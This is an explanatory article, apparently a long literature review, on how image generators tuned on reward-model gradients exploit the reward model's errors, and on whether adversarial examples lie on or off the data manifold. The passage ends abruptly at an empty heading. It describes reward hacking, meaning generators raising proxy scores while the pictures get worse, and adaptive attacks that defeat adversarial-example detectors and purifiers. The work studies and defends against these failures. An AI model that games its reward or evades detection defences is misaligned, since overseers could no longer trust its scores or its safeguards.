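# On-manifold and off-manifold exploitation of reward models by generators trained on reward gradients

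## Reward models, generators trained on their gradients, and the data manifold

A reward model, or evaluator, is a neural network that scores outputs in place of a slower or more expensive judge, such as a person, a simulator or a laboratory test. Its score is differentiable, so a computer can work out which small changes to an output would raise the score. Engineers use that information to train generators, the networks that produce pictures, molecules or control signals. The outputs often improve at first and then get worse. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) tuned the picture generator Stable Diffusion on a network that rates the beauty of pictures from 1 to 10. The pictures initially improved, but later became near-copies of one another that scored high and looked wrong.

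Some researchers think that the generator has left the region of realistic pictures, where the evaluator had training examples, and that the evaluator's scores for such pictures therefore mean little. Others think that the training data could well have contained such pictures and that the evaluator misjudges them.

A generator's reward score can rise while the quality of its pictures falls. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a newer generator, FLUX.1-dev, with an established reward-gradient method called ReFL. The score that ReFL was maximising rose from 0.289 to 0.298, while the share of pictures that human raters marked excellent overall fell from 5.3 to 3.1 percent. Shen and colleagues had reimplemented ReFL and were proposing a competitor to it, which is a reason for some caution about the exact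 size of the fall. They also list known biases of popular reward models: one scores reddish pictures higher, another purple ones, and a third overexposed ones.

The general name for this is reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy until performance on the true objective gets worse. Here the true objective is the true score, meaning whatever the evaluator is meant to predict. For images that is human judgement, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as reward scores going up while people like the images less.

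### From preferences to a gradient

Some evaluators learn from ratings on a scale. Most recent ones for pictures learn from comparisons. For the reward model HPSv3, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, gathered 1.17 million judgements in which someone looked at two pictures made for the same prompt and chose one. The network gives each picture a number r, and the standard model turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

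P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

A gap of 1 between the scores corresponds to a 73 percent chance that people choose the higher-scoring picture, and a gap of 2 to 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons. HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread for each score, to allow for careless or divided annotators, but the principle is the same. The network also scores pictures unlike any that the annotators compared, but training does not fix those scores, which depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

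Even on familiar material, reward models match human preferences imperfectly. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes a successor to HPSv3 that picks the human favourite in 86.7 percent of pairs on the HPSv3 benchmark, 9.8 points more than HPSv3. Some of the remaining 13.3 percent may reflect disagreement among people rather than model error, since annotators often split on which of two pictures is better.

Now suppose a generator G turns random noise z into an output x = G(z), and the evaluator gives it the score r(G(z)). The reward gradient g is the derivative of r with respect to x. For a picture it holds one number per pixel and colour channel, each stating how fast the score would rise if that value went up. The chain rule carries g back into the generator, and there are two places for it to go:

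- with respect to the generator's weights θ, the gradient is (∂G/∂θ)ᵀ g;
- with respect to the noise z, the gradient is (∂G/∂z)ᵀ g.

The matrices of derivatives ∂G/∂θ and ∂G/∂z are Jacobians. They describe how the output changes with a small change in each weight or noise value.

Fine-tuning follows the gradient on the weights to maximise the average of r(G(z)) over many prompts and draws of noise, and it changes every picture the generator makes afterwards. Following the gradient on the noise leaves the generator unchanged. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) do this in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, starting from an ordinary random z and running a new search for each picture. The search space is still large, since the noise for FLUX has 65,536 components, according to Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity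 Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*.

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a clean picture x₀ and mix in Gaussian noise ε, giving xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε, where the share of noise grows with the step number t until almost nothing of the picture remains. They train a network to predict ε from xₜ and t by reducing the squared error of its prediction. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps, often 50, with the text prompt as a further input. If the sampler is deterministic, the prompt and the starting noise determine the final picture, so the whole chain of steps is a single function G. This also holds for samplers that add fresh noise at every step, provided z includes all of that noise. Passing a gradient back through the full chain takes a lot of computation and can be unstable,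 so several methods pass it back through only the last step or the last few.

### The data manifold and the parts of a gradient

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels is a point in a space of 786,432 dimensions, and nearly every point in that space looks like static. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which one draws pixel values at random until a person recognises a natural image, which in practice would never happen. Yet any real picture has close neighbours that are also realistic, since one can always deform it slightly and still have a natural image. These two observations motivate the manifold hypothesis, which holds that such data lie on a smooth surface, called the data manifold, whose dimension d is far smaller than the dimension D of the surrounding space. For images, d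 is roughly the number of independent ways to change a realistic picture while keeping it realistic.

*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of d for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each: about 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. It adds that an older method gave estimates that were much too low for several image datasets. Such different values for two digits are hard to reconcile with a single manifold that has the same dimension everywhere. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) found that common image datasets lie on disconnected pieces whose dimensions differ. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues discuss a further relaxation, in which the data cluster near a manifold without lying exactly on it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls even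 this approximate version controversial, but argues that it is roughly right for images. For real images, "on the manifold" is therefore an idealisation that means something closer to "in a region where data are reasonably common".

The idealisation earns its place because it splits any direction of change in two. At a point on the manifold, the tangent directions run along the surface and the normal directions point straight out of it. Any vector is the sum of a tangent and a normal component, and Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, apply this split to the reward gradient:

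g = g∥ + g⊥.

Moving a realistic picture along the tangent component g∥ produces another realistic picture, for instance with different light or a different pose, while moving it along the normal component g⊥ makes it unrealistic. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes tangent moves as generally safer and normal moves as likely to degrade quality.

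In Wang and colleagues' toy case, the data are points on a circle of radius 1 in a 32-dimensional space. Each point has one tangent direction and 31 normal ones. A step of length 0.1 in the normal direction pointing away from the centre ends 0.1 off the circle, while a tangent step of the same length ends only about 0.005 off it, because the circle curves little over that distance. They trained a small diffusion model on the circle, then tuned it on pairs of points in which the one on the right half was always preferred. The standard method they tested moved the samples to the right, as intended, but also pushed many of them off the circle. That method learns directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model, so the experiment illustrates the geometry but does not test reward gradients.

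With so many normal directions, a gradient pointing in a random direction would point mostly off the surface. For the circle, about 31/32 of its squared length would be normal to the circle. Reward gradients are not random, so their normal share has to be measured.

### Two kinds of exploit

An exploit is an output whose evaluator score has gone up while its true score has not. An off-manifold exploit lies outside the evaluator's training distribution. An on-manifold exploit could have come from the data distribution, but the evaluator still scores it wrongly.

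Tang and colleagues distinguish two types of reward hacking in nearly the same way. In one, the reward function allows shortcuts, and the optimised samples remain barely distinguishable from ordinary ones. In the other, the samples fall outside what the pretrained generator could produce. They measure departure from the generator's original distribution rather than from the evaluator's training data. These distributions can differ, so the choice of reference can determine how a picture is classified.

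Published examples include candidates for both on-manifold and off-manifold exploitation. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator tuned on HPSv3 and asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. It added an unrequested person and still received a high score. A picture of a person in the snow looks natural even though it doesn't match the prompt, so this is a candidate for on-manifold exploitation. Hong and colleagues, who trained with reinforcement learning (which uses only the scores, not their gradients), show cruder failures: warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merging into a bear's head. These don't look like real photographs, which makes them candidates for off-manifold exploitation. But reward models learn largely from pictures made by other generators, some of which may well have had extra limbs too, so a strange look alone does not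 prove that a picture lies outside the reward model's training distribution.

### An example in the plane

A two-dimensional example can show both failures. Suppose all data lie on the horizontal axis, so every example has the form (x₁, 0). Let the true score be x₁ − 2|x₂|, which increases to the right and drops steeply above and below the axis. The evaluator can learn from labels on the axis that the coefficient of x₁ is 1, but any coefficient of x₂ fits equally well because x₂ is always zero. If training leaves that coefficient at 0.5, the learned score is x₁ + 0.5x₂, which exactly matches the true score on the data.

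The learned score's gradient is (1, 0.5) everywhere, with tangent component (1, 0) and normal component (0, 0.5). From a point on the axis, a step t(1, 0.5) along the gradient raises the learned score by t + 0.25t = 1.25t. The true score changes by t − 2 × 0.5t = 0, because the loss from leaving the axis cancels the gain from moving right, however large t is. A step t(1, 0) along the axis raises both scores by t.

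Removing the normal component from the step t(1, 0.5) while keeping its length reduces the gain in learned score by only about a tenth. The resulting horizontal step raises both the learned and true scores by about 1.12t, whereas the original step does not improve the true score.

Suppose the true score on the axis instead rises with x₁ as before only up to x₁ = 2, then falls with slope −0.5, while the learned score stays the same. The learned score could miss this fall if labels were plentiful to the left of 2 and sparse or noisy to the right, so that a straight line seemed a good enough fit. A generator held strictly to the axis follows the learned score past the best point at x₁ = 2 and keeps going. At x₁ = 4 the learned score is 4 and the true score is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The output never leaves the axis, so there is no normal component to remove.

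| Output, starting from (0, 0) | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2), along the full gradient | 5 | 0 |
| (4, 0), along the axis, original true score | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 0), along the axis, changed true score | 4 | 1 |

### What depends on the answer

If exploits are mostly like those in the first row of the table, a constraint on the generator might stop them. The usual one is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the output distribution moves away from a reference, normally the generator before tuning. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute such drift, and a loss of variety, to aggressive optimisation. They add a term that directly penalises departure from the pretrained distribution, and report up to 29 percent more diversity than KL-tuned models at the same peak reward. In noise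 optimisation, the corresponding constraint keeps z typical of Gaussian noise and, like the penalties on the generator, needs no new human judgements. When Tang and colleagues optimised an aesthetic score under such a constraint, the pictures no longer scored lower on two other reward models that were not used in the optimisation.

Constraints help much less with the case in the last row. A limit on the distance travelled could hold the output at x₁ = 2, but only if someone knew that the true score peaks there, and a tighter limit would block real improvement. The error is in the evaluator, and correcting it requires labels from the region where its score is wrong.

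Hong and colleagues give an idea of how large such errors can be. They paired pictures that had visible defects with clean ones for the same prompt and checked which one each evaluator scored higher. A widely used aesthetic score was higher for the clean picture in 84 of 202 pairs (42 percent), which is worse than chance. An evaluator they built for this purpose from about 200 example images reached 80 percent.

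## The argument that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold

Researchers disagreed about where image classifiers' errors lie years before they asked the same question about reward models. An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "plane" or "ship". An adversarial example is an input, found by optimisation, that the network misclassifies, usually a correctly classified picture plus a change too small for a person to notice. The optimisation follows the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the picture, much as reward-based training follows the gradient of the reward model's score.

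### From rare pockets to a tilted boundary

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. They found such a change for every network and picture they tried. On MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise did much less harm. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51 percent of them correctly.

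"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" proposed that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets". Random sampling almost never lands in a pocket, but the pockets are spread so densely that every picture has one nearby. The paper compared them to the rational numbers. A real number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

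In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets, but kept the idea that they lie away from the data. The same adversarial example often fools networks with different designs and training sets, which would be odd if each network had its own pockets. When they moved a digit steadily along one adversarial direction, the errors filled a continuous range of step lengths, and the network was right only in a narrow band around the original. They also fed Gaussian noise to a network trained on MNIST, and for 98 percent of these inputs it gave some digit a probability above one half. They attributed the errors to linearity. If a score is wᵀx, moving each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows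 with n.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that the ordinary score wᵀx also grows with n, so the change does not grow relative to the score. When they enlarged pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, a linear classifier became no easier to fool. They also pointed out that nobody had given a mechanism by which training would create pockets. In their account, the boundary between two classes cuts through the surface on which the data lie and continues beyond it, where no data determine its angle. The boundary can tilt until it is almost parallel to the surface and still separate the data correctly, but a short step off the surface then crosses it.

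### Defences based on probability

If adversarial examples are improbable under the data distribution, a defender can estimate the probability of each input and reject or repair the improbable ones. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector on the explicit assumption that adversarial examples do not lie on the data manifold. They compared the activations φ(x) in the network's last hidden layer with those of training pictures xᵢ from the class that the network had predicted:

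K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / s²),

where s sets how near a neighbour must be to count. A low K means that the picture is unlike the other members of its supposed class. Together with a measure of the network's uncertainty, K gave a detector that could rank a random adversarial digit as more suspicious than a random clean or noisy one about 93 percent of the time.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, estimated a picture's probability from its pixels. They used PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions gives a probability for the whole picture. They trained the model on clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. It typically gave adversarial pictures likelihoods several orders of magnitude below those of clean ones. To repair a picture, PixelDefend replaces each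 pixel's value in turn with the most probable one within a small range, then passes the result to the unchanged classifier. Song and colleagues report that accuracy under the strongest attack they tried rose from 32 to 70 percent. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) likens the method to MagNet, a defence with separate components for detecting and repairing inputs.

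Song and colleagues found that random noise also pushed pictures into regions of low likelihood but harmed the classifier far less than adversarial changes did. This complicates their explanation, because it shows that low probability alone does not cause the errors and that the direction of the change also matters.

### How adaptive attacks broke the defences

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and includes it in the optimisation. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detectors, including the one based on K. On MNIST, they evaded it by adding a penalty for low K to the attack's objective. This required raising the average length of the change from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, they did not need to adapt the attack, because 80 percent of the adversarial examples already had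 a higher K than the original pictures. K compares hidden activations, which a successful attack moves towards the wrong class, so a higher K does not show that these adversarial examples lie on the data manifold.

Another of the ten detectors used principal component analysis, which describes each image by its components along directions ordered by how much the data vary. Adversarial digits had unusually large components in the directions of least variation. Carlini and Wagner found that this seemingly direct evidence that the digits were off the data manifold came from the border pixels of MNIST images, which are nearly always exactly zero in real digits and slightly positive in adversarial ones. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10. They also tried projecting every digit onto the leading components before classifying it, which removes any change in the other directions, but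 this did not make a convolutional network (the usual design for images) more robust.

Song and colleagues had dismissed an attack through the whole PixelDefend system as impractical, because it would have to carry gradients back through a long chain of pixel replacements. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) carried out such an attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They ran the repair step normally in the forward direction and treated it as the identity function in the backward direction. The approximation works because a repaired picture is nearly the same as the original. Their attack cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by PixelDefend to 9 percent, from 95 percent on clean pictures, without changing any pixel by more than about 3 percent of its range.

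Athalye and colleagues' attack on Defense-GAN bears most directly on where the errors lie. Defense-GAN has a generator G trained to produce digits. For each input x it searches for the noise z whose output G(z) is closest to x, and classifies G(z) instead. In principle this removes everything off the generator's surface. Athalye and colleagues searched over z themselves, minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c·ℓ(G(z)),

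where ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong answer. The search succeeded for every digit, with changes 1.46 times as large as an undefended classifier required. The resulting pictures lie exactly on the generator's surface, so a perfect projection would leave them as they are. The real projection was imperfect. It moved these pictures and often undid the error, and a second attack, designed around that imperfection, worked only 45 percent of the time.

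*Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) concludes that gradient-based attacks have overcome both the detection and the projection approach. These failures are clearer evidence against the defences than against the claim that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. An attacker who beats PixelCNN may have found pictures that the data could contain, or only pictures whose probability PixelCNN overestimates. The pictures that beat Defense-GAN are known to lie on the generator's surface, but they may still be off the data manifold, because generators also produce some malformed digits.

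### Why training leaves steep gradients off the data

Tanay and Griffin showed that a boundary can tilt, and a later theorem gives a reason to expect steep gradients off the data after ordinary training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study a network with d inputs and m hidden neurons,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢᵀx),

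whose sign gives the class, y = +1 or −1. Each component of wᵢ starts as a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each uᵢ is +1/√m or −1/√m at random and never changes. Gradient descent adjusts the wᵢ to reduce the loss L(yN(x)), where L(q) = log(1 + e^(−q)). The crucial assumption is that all training data lie in a linear subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ directions orthogonal to the data.

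For a training example (xⱼ, yⱼ), the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is

L′(yⱼN(xⱼ)) · yⱼ · uᵢ · 1[wᵢᵀxⱼ > 0] · xⱼ,

where 1[...] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Everything in front of xⱼ is a single number, so each update adds some multiple of a data point to wᵢ. After any number of updates,

wᵢ(final) = wᵢ(initial) + Σⱼ cᵢⱼxⱼ.

Every xⱼ lies in P, so the sum has no component orthogonal to P. The orthogonal part of wᵢ, written vᵢ, therefore keeps its random initial value. Likewise, the coefficient of x₂ in the earlier example in the plane was arbitrary because the data never constrained it.

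Now take a point x₀ in P and suppose that k of the m neurons are active there, meaning that wᵢᵀx₀ is positive. Only active neurons contribute to the gradient of N at x₀, and its normal component is

g⊥ = Σ uᵢvᵢ, summed over the active neurons.

Which neurons are active does not depend on the vᵢ, because x₀ is orthogonal to all of them. The sum therefore consists of independent random vectors. Each of the ℓ components of vᵢ has variance 1/d, and uᵢ² = 1/m, so each component of g⊥ has variance k/(md) and the expected squared length of g⊥ is kℓ/(md). A standard bound on Gaussian vectors then gives, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16),

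‖g⊥‖ ≥ √( ½ · (k/m) · (ℓ/d) ).

The lower bound depends only on the share of neurons that are active and the share of directions that are orthogonal to the data. If both shares are one half, the bound is about 0.35. If 90 percent of the directions are orthogonal instead, it rises to 0.47. Neither more training data from P nor longer training would shrink the vᵢ.

Melamed and colleagues prove a second theorem because a steep gradient at one point does not guarantee that the class changes further along. It shows that, with high probability, moving a given point of P along a single direction orthogonal to P, forwards for one class and backwards for the other, changes the network's answer. The distance needed is at most 8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ), where k′ is the number of active neurons whose uᵢ has the opposite sign to N(x₀). For points near the boundary, this is small compared with the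 length of a typical input. The proof also requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows at most three hidden neurons with the 784 pixels of MNIST. A network with 100 hidden neurons and 150,528 inputs, a common size for photographs, would need about 67,000 orthogonal directions. Melamed and colleagues regard this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique, and the bound on the gradient does not need it.

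Both results assume that the data lie in a flat subspace and that training doesn't use weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step, which would also shrink the vᵢ. Real pictures fit the first assumption only roughly. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95 percent of the variance, but the pictures still vary a little in the others, so training has some effect on the weights there. On a curved manifold, the argument covers only directions outside the span of the data. The earlier circle in 32 dimensions, if centred on the origin, spans only a plane, so training doesn't change the weights in 30 of its 31 normal directions, but it does change those in the remaining direction, which points away from the centre. Melamed and colleagues leave the general curved case as an open problem.

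### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, had earlier proposed a model of the boundary that does not require flat data. In their simulation, the data formed a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with red and blue points arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. The trained network's boundary was another nearly horizontal sheet, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the colours. It stayed very close to the data everywhere, dipping slightly below the red squares and rising slightly above the blue ones.

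In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In the first, called clinging, the decision boundary moves close to the data manifold. In the second, called dimpling, it bends slightly around the training points until each is on the correct side. Neighbouring points of different classes need different scores, and a shallow dimple is enough to separate them if the score changes steeply with distance from the manifold. The steep gradient perpendicular to the manifold therefore makes training easier, but it also means that a short step in that direction moves any image into the wrong class.

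Both phases are visible when the data form a line in a square or a plane in a cube. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues could measure only the average distance from test pictures to the decision boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated with no further decline. That is consistent with the clinging phase, but the distance was small from the start, and dimples can't be detected from a single average.

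Their main experiment on real pictures compares attacks along the manifold with attacks away from it. To approximate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it. Slightly changing any one number in the code moves the reconstruction in a particular direction, and the directions for all the numbers span a flat surface that approximates the manifold near that picture. They then ran an attack that takes many small steps along the classifier's gradient, once with no constraint, once with every step projected onto the flat surface, and once with the part along the surface removed from every step. ImageNet, the third dataset below, is a large collection of photographs.

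| Dataset | Pixel values | Dimensions of local surface | On-surface distance, relative to unconstrained | Off-surface distance, relative to unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.64 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.23 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.70 | 1.02 |

Forbidding movement along the surface barely lengthened the change the attack needed, while forbidding movement off it made the change about four to six times as long. Off-surface changes were faint noise around the object, whereas on-surface changes made visual sense. One coloured a plane and shortened its wings to make it more like a bird, and another added a loop to the top of a 7 to make it a 9. On ImageNet, even the longer on-surface changes were spread over so many pixels that most were too small to notice.

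Much of the gap in distance comes from the number of dimensions. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions is on average about √(3,072/128) = 4.9 times as long as its projection onto a 128-dimensional surface. Shamir and colleagues measured the same ratio for the unconstrained attacks and got 3.7 on MNIST, 5.6 on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on ImageNet, compared with 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 for random vectors. The attacks were therefore more concentrated in normal directions than random vectors only on CIFAR-10. If the classifier is roughly linear over such short steps, the attack ratio also predicts how much further an on-surface attack must go, and the measured values of 3.64, 6.23 and 5.70 are close to those predictions. Small off-manifold steps cause errors mainly because there are so many normal directions, and the experiment gives little sign that training makes the gradient in each of them unusually steep.

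*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives better evidence, from synthetic data on circles, that adversarial changes point off the manifold more often than random changes would. With a single normal direction, 88 percent of adversarial changes came within 10 degrees of it, compared with about 11 percent for random directions in a plane. The similar results with 100 or 500 normal directions are weaker evidence, because nearly every random vector in those spaces is also almost normal to the circle.

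The approximation to the manifold is also coarse. The MNIST surface has 16 dimensions, well below the estimates cited earlier for single digits, so some changes that count as off the surface may be ordinary variation in handwriting. The autoencoder's errors are also larger than many of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between a picture and its reconstruction was 7.88, while the average on-surface attack had a length of 1.87.

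### Cheap errors off the manifold and possible errors on it

An attack that minimizes the size of the change returns the nearest error it can find. If one error lies 0.3 from the input, perpendicular to the manifold, and another lies 1.9 away along the manifold, the attack returns the first, and its results don't show whether the second exists. A generator trained on reward gradients has no comparable limit on how far its outputs may move, so the more distant error may matter just as much.

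The on-surface attacks of Shamir and colleagues do not settle whether classifiers make errors on or near the data manifold. The attacks stop when the classifier changes its answer, but the new answer need not be a mistake. When a classifier calls an altered 7 a 9, it is right if the picture now looks like a 9 and wrong if people would still read it as a 7. Telling these cases apart requires human labels for the altered pictures, because the distances alone are not enough.

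Other results suggest that on-manifold errors do occur. The digits that Athalye and colleagues found on the generator's surface may be examples. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) says that an experiment with data on two concentric spheres refutes the claim that adversarial examples must have low density.

Melamed and colleagues also tested what happens when the off-manifold weakness shrinks. They projected MNIST onto a known 32-dimensional subspace and trained three-layer networks with progressively smaller initial weights in the first layer. With smaller initial weights, attacks orthogonal to the subspace needed larger perturbations, as the theory predicts, while the perturbation size needed for attacks within the subspace hardly changed.

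## The evidence for adversarial examples on the data manifold

Nobody knows the exact manifold of real images, so an attack meant to stay on it may leave it without anyone noticing. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) avoids this problem by using synthetic data whose manifold has a simple formula. It is often called by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*.

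### Errors on a sphere

The data are spread uniformly over two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network must tell which sphere a point comes from. The attack starts from a random point and takes up to 1,000 small steps along the gradient of the network's loss. After each step, it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, so the point stays on its sphere and keeps its true class. Any misclassification the attack finds is therefore a real error on the data manifold.

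Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it correctly classified all 20 million new points in the test set. The attack still found errors, and on the inner sphere the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

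A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and d the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In n dimensions, whatever the classifier, d is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof uses a known result about caps, the pieces that a flat cut slices off a sphere. Of all error regions of a given size, a cap is the furthest, on average, from the rest of the sphere. In three dimensions, a cap around the pole with 1 percent of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, because the squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, which gives each coordinate a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. A cap with 1 percent of the surface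 therefore starts only 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 0.10, and a typical point has to move only about that far to reach it.

The maximum distance grows very slowly as errors become rarer. Doubling it from 0.10 would require the error rate to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000, and at 1 in 10 million it is still only about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues compared the formula with networks of three designs. The measured distances were close to the maximum whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, so the nearest errors were not unusually close for networks with those error rates.

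A simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, separated the spheres perfectly, with no on-manifold errors, when it had unlimited training data. With one million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong and on-manifold errors still existed.

At each point on the spheres, 499 of the 500 directions run along the surface, whereas pictures have far more normal directions than tangent ones. The experiment therefore shows that on-manifold errors can exist close to the data, but it can't show how they compare with off-manifold errors in pictures.

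Real data may also be less concentrated than points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1 percent of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network that misclassified 0.7 percent of digits had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the shape of the data did not force the errors to be that close. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to estimate the limit that concentration places on robustness for any dataset, and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) improved the estimate. For CIFAR-10, Prescott and colleagues found that the distribution of images would allow an imperfect classifier to withstand all changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on more than 93 percent of images.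 They concluded that concentration is not the main reason current classifiers fail.

### Attacks through a generative model

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for on-manifold errors in pictures by attacking classifiers through generators. They used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CelebA (faces) and their own dataset, FONTS, which contains the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A differentiable program makes the FONTS pictures, so their manifold is known and gradients can pass through the program.

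They first checked where ordinary adversarial pictures lie relative to the manifold. On FONTS, the nearest point on the manifold to an adversarial picture was almost always the original picture, so the change was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. This confirms that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but it is weak evidence that they are biased toward leaving it. A random change would also be nearly perpendicular, because only six of the 784 directions are tangent to the manifold when the typeface and letter are fixed.

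Recent studies suggest that ordinary attacks move pictures off the data manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026) found that attacks on a model that links pictures with text shifted its internal representations in directions that clean pictures rarely use. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a classifier assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, this set varies in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real pictures of one class vary in about 10 by the same measure. A set that fills so much of the space passes close to every picture, so a short step off the manifold can reach it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attacks better. This account explains why off-manifold errors are so easy to find, but it doesn't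 show how many errors lie on the manifold.

For the on-manifold attack on real pictures, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A VAE-GAN is an autoencoder, with an encoder that turns a picture into a code z and a decoder that turns z back into a picture. A further network learns to tell the decoder's pictures from real ones, and its verdicts are used to make the decoder's output more realistic. The attack changes the code of a test picture by a small amount ζ to maximise

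L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y),

where dec is the decoder, f the classifier, y the correct class and L the classifier's loss. No component of ζ may exceed 0.3. On FONTS, the attack could also use the true generating program in place of a learned decoder.

The successful on-manifold attacks changed meaningful features of the image. One removed the tail of an 8 and another the collar of a pullover, whereas ordinary attacks added what looked like random noise. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples "significantly harder to obtain" than ordinary ones. This is unsurprising, since the on-manifold attack could vary only six numbers on FONTS and ten in the VAE-GANs' codes, while an ordinary attack can vary every pixel.

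A learned decoder only approximates the data manifold, so it can produce off-manifold pictures. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their adversarial letters are malformed and that most of the adversarial faces are not very realistic. A classifier's mistake on such a picture may be an off-manifold error. This objection doesn't apply to the results on FONTS with the true generating program, because every picture that program produces is valid.

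The attack may also change a picture's true class. Stutz and colleagues count a picture as adversarial only if its original class is still the most probable under the true data distribution. They try to ensure this with a separate decoder for each class, so that a decoder trained on 5s should produce only 5s. When they trained one VAE-GAN on all classes, the attack often turned one character into another, even with a smaller limit on ζ.

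### On-manifold errors and test error

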